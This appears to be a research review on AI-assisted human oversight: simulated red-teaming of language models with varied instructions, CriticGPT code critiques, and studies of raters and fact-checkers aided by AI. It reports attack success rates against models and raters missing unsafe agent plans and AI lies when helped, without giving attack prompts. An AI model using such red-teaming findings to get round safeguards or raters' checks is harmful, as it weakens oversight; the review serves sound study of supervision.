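Those figures come from more than 20,000 attacks but only five original sets of instructions. Judging from the averages, two of the five had examples and two had definitions. The researchers did not add or remove examples and definitions themselves, so anything else unusual about those sets could have caused the differences.

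They did control how precisely the instructions named the harm. The success rate was 18.3% for a broad category, 16.1% for a narrower one and 17.3% for a specific harm within it. On one model, attacks involving physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time with the broad wording and about 5% with either of the more precise wordings. Naming something like loss of life or ricin apparently made the model refuse.

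No people took part in the simulations, so the results are only indirect evidence about novices. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a definition may lower the success rate by making an AI model refuse. A definition wouldn't make a human red-teamer refuse, and might help them recognise a flaw. The simulations could not show this benefit, because the AI judge identified all the flaws.

Examples might well help people who don't know how to start, like the students who sent the shopping assistant ordinary requests. But examples could also lead everyone to imitate the same attack, which would raise the success rate even if the group found fewer distinct flaws.

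### Showing people an AI's criticism

AI can also help testers during the search. With this help, the students' success rate against the shopping assistant rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, but nobody checked how many of the extra successes were real. Studies of raters are more informative because they use items with known answers.

An early study, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), tested CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to criticise AI-written code. Contractors hid subtle bugs in Python programs and were asked to choose bugs that an AI critic missed in at least one of three attempts. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of these bugs than other contractors did, although these reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

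Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than those who worked alone. They also reported more imaginary or trivial problems, though fewer than CriticGPT did by itself.

OpenAI then tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. Second raters who read CriticGPT's criticism of an answer substantially lowered its rating in 24% of cases. Second raters who read no criticism gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison favors CriticGPT because the 24% covers only answers it had criticized, which probably contained more errors to begin with. An unaided person might also have found problems in more than 6% of those answers.

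Today's models are much stronger than CriticGPT, but the newer results with crowd workers are less encouraging. Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet suggested up to three answers, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini split the task into parts, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Unaided raters were right 62.5% of the time. The results with help were:

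| Kind of help | AI alone | Raters with help | AI errors corrected without help | AI errors corrected with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answers (Sonnet) | 65.3% | 61.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Task split into parts (Gemini) | 63.4% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

The raters corrected far fewer of the AI's errors, but overall accuracy hardly changed because they also agreed with the AI more often when it was right. The researchers ran the conditions as separate studies and could not confirm random assignment, so some of the difference may come from who took part.

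Help had the same effect when people judged whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Raters recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with suggested answers and 84.9% with the split task. Help also made false alarms on safe plans less common, but a company that cares mainly about missed dangers would have done better without it.

Offering alternatives did not encourage people to think for themselves. Sonnet's suggestions appeared in random order, with nothing to show which was its top choice. When that choice was wrong and another suggestion was right, raters who picked from the list still rarely chose the right one (11% of the time on a set of tasks about detecting lies by AI models).

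The effect of AI help depends on what the AI shows people. Jain and colleagues compared several versions of an AI fact-checker on 280 sentences it was unsure about. Crowd workers without help were right 69.3% of the time, and those who saw only the AI's search results and quotations from web pages were right 73.3% of the time. This second group did better than unaided workers when the AI's verdict was right, and no worse when it was wrong. Workers who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, but worse than unaided workers when it was wrong.

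The search results and quotations, which had helped earlier, made no significant difference in the later wave, when the workers had more practice. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Assistance that helps beginners may therefore hinder them a few months later.

The display can also affect how many flaws people find. In a controlled study, people found more problematic explanations with *ExCritique* (2026), an interactive tool for criticising AI-written explanations, than with a simpler baseline tool. Both groups had a tool, so the study doesn't show how they would have done without one.

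None of these studies compared novices with AI help to experts without it, so it is still unknown whether AI help can bring a novice up to an expert's level. McAleese's contractors were already experienced, and the studies by Shi and Jain used crowd workers and had no separate expert group.

### AI reviewers on their own

If a rater with AI help is no better than the AI alone, a company may question whether it needs the rater. On Jain's full set of 1,918 sentences, the AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time. Individual crowd workers in the first wave were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of about five workers was right 80.6% of the time. The more practised workers in the later wave were individually right 82.7% of the time, still less often than the AI.

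The AI's lead over the crowd was much smaller in the study by Shi and colleagues, but they had chosen tasks that were hard for AI models, rejecting any set on which a trial model scored 70% or more. The AI would probably have been further ahead on ordinary work.

People can still add something to a reviewer that is better on average if they make different mistakes from it. Either Sonnet or the unaided raters had the right answer on 78.0% of Shi's items. A second AI model seems to add less. On the items held back for testing, at least one of Sonnet and Gemini was right 74.9% of the time, compared with 78.1% to 79.1% for the raters and one of the models.

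To decide whether to believe the AI or the crowd, Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise used the crowd's majority vote. This raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the crowd workers could see the AI's search results. Some of that extra gain may have come from practice, because those ratings came later, and in a still later wave the same method reached 90.3% with unaided workers.

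Shi and colleagues had less success across 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and pairings of people with AI. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination in hindsight, the results averaged 0.3 percentage points worse than using whichever source was more accurate. Confidence measures help little when the AI is confidently wrong, because the company then never asks a person.

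AI reviewers are now an alternative to specialists as well as to crowds. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Several said an AI reviewer had found a problem that the human reviewers missed. One thought the AI reviews were very good on technical matters, but that human reviewers made "points that can only come from years of experience". Most of these remarks concern points that the scientists had already judged correct, so they don't show how many false alarms the AI reviewers raised.
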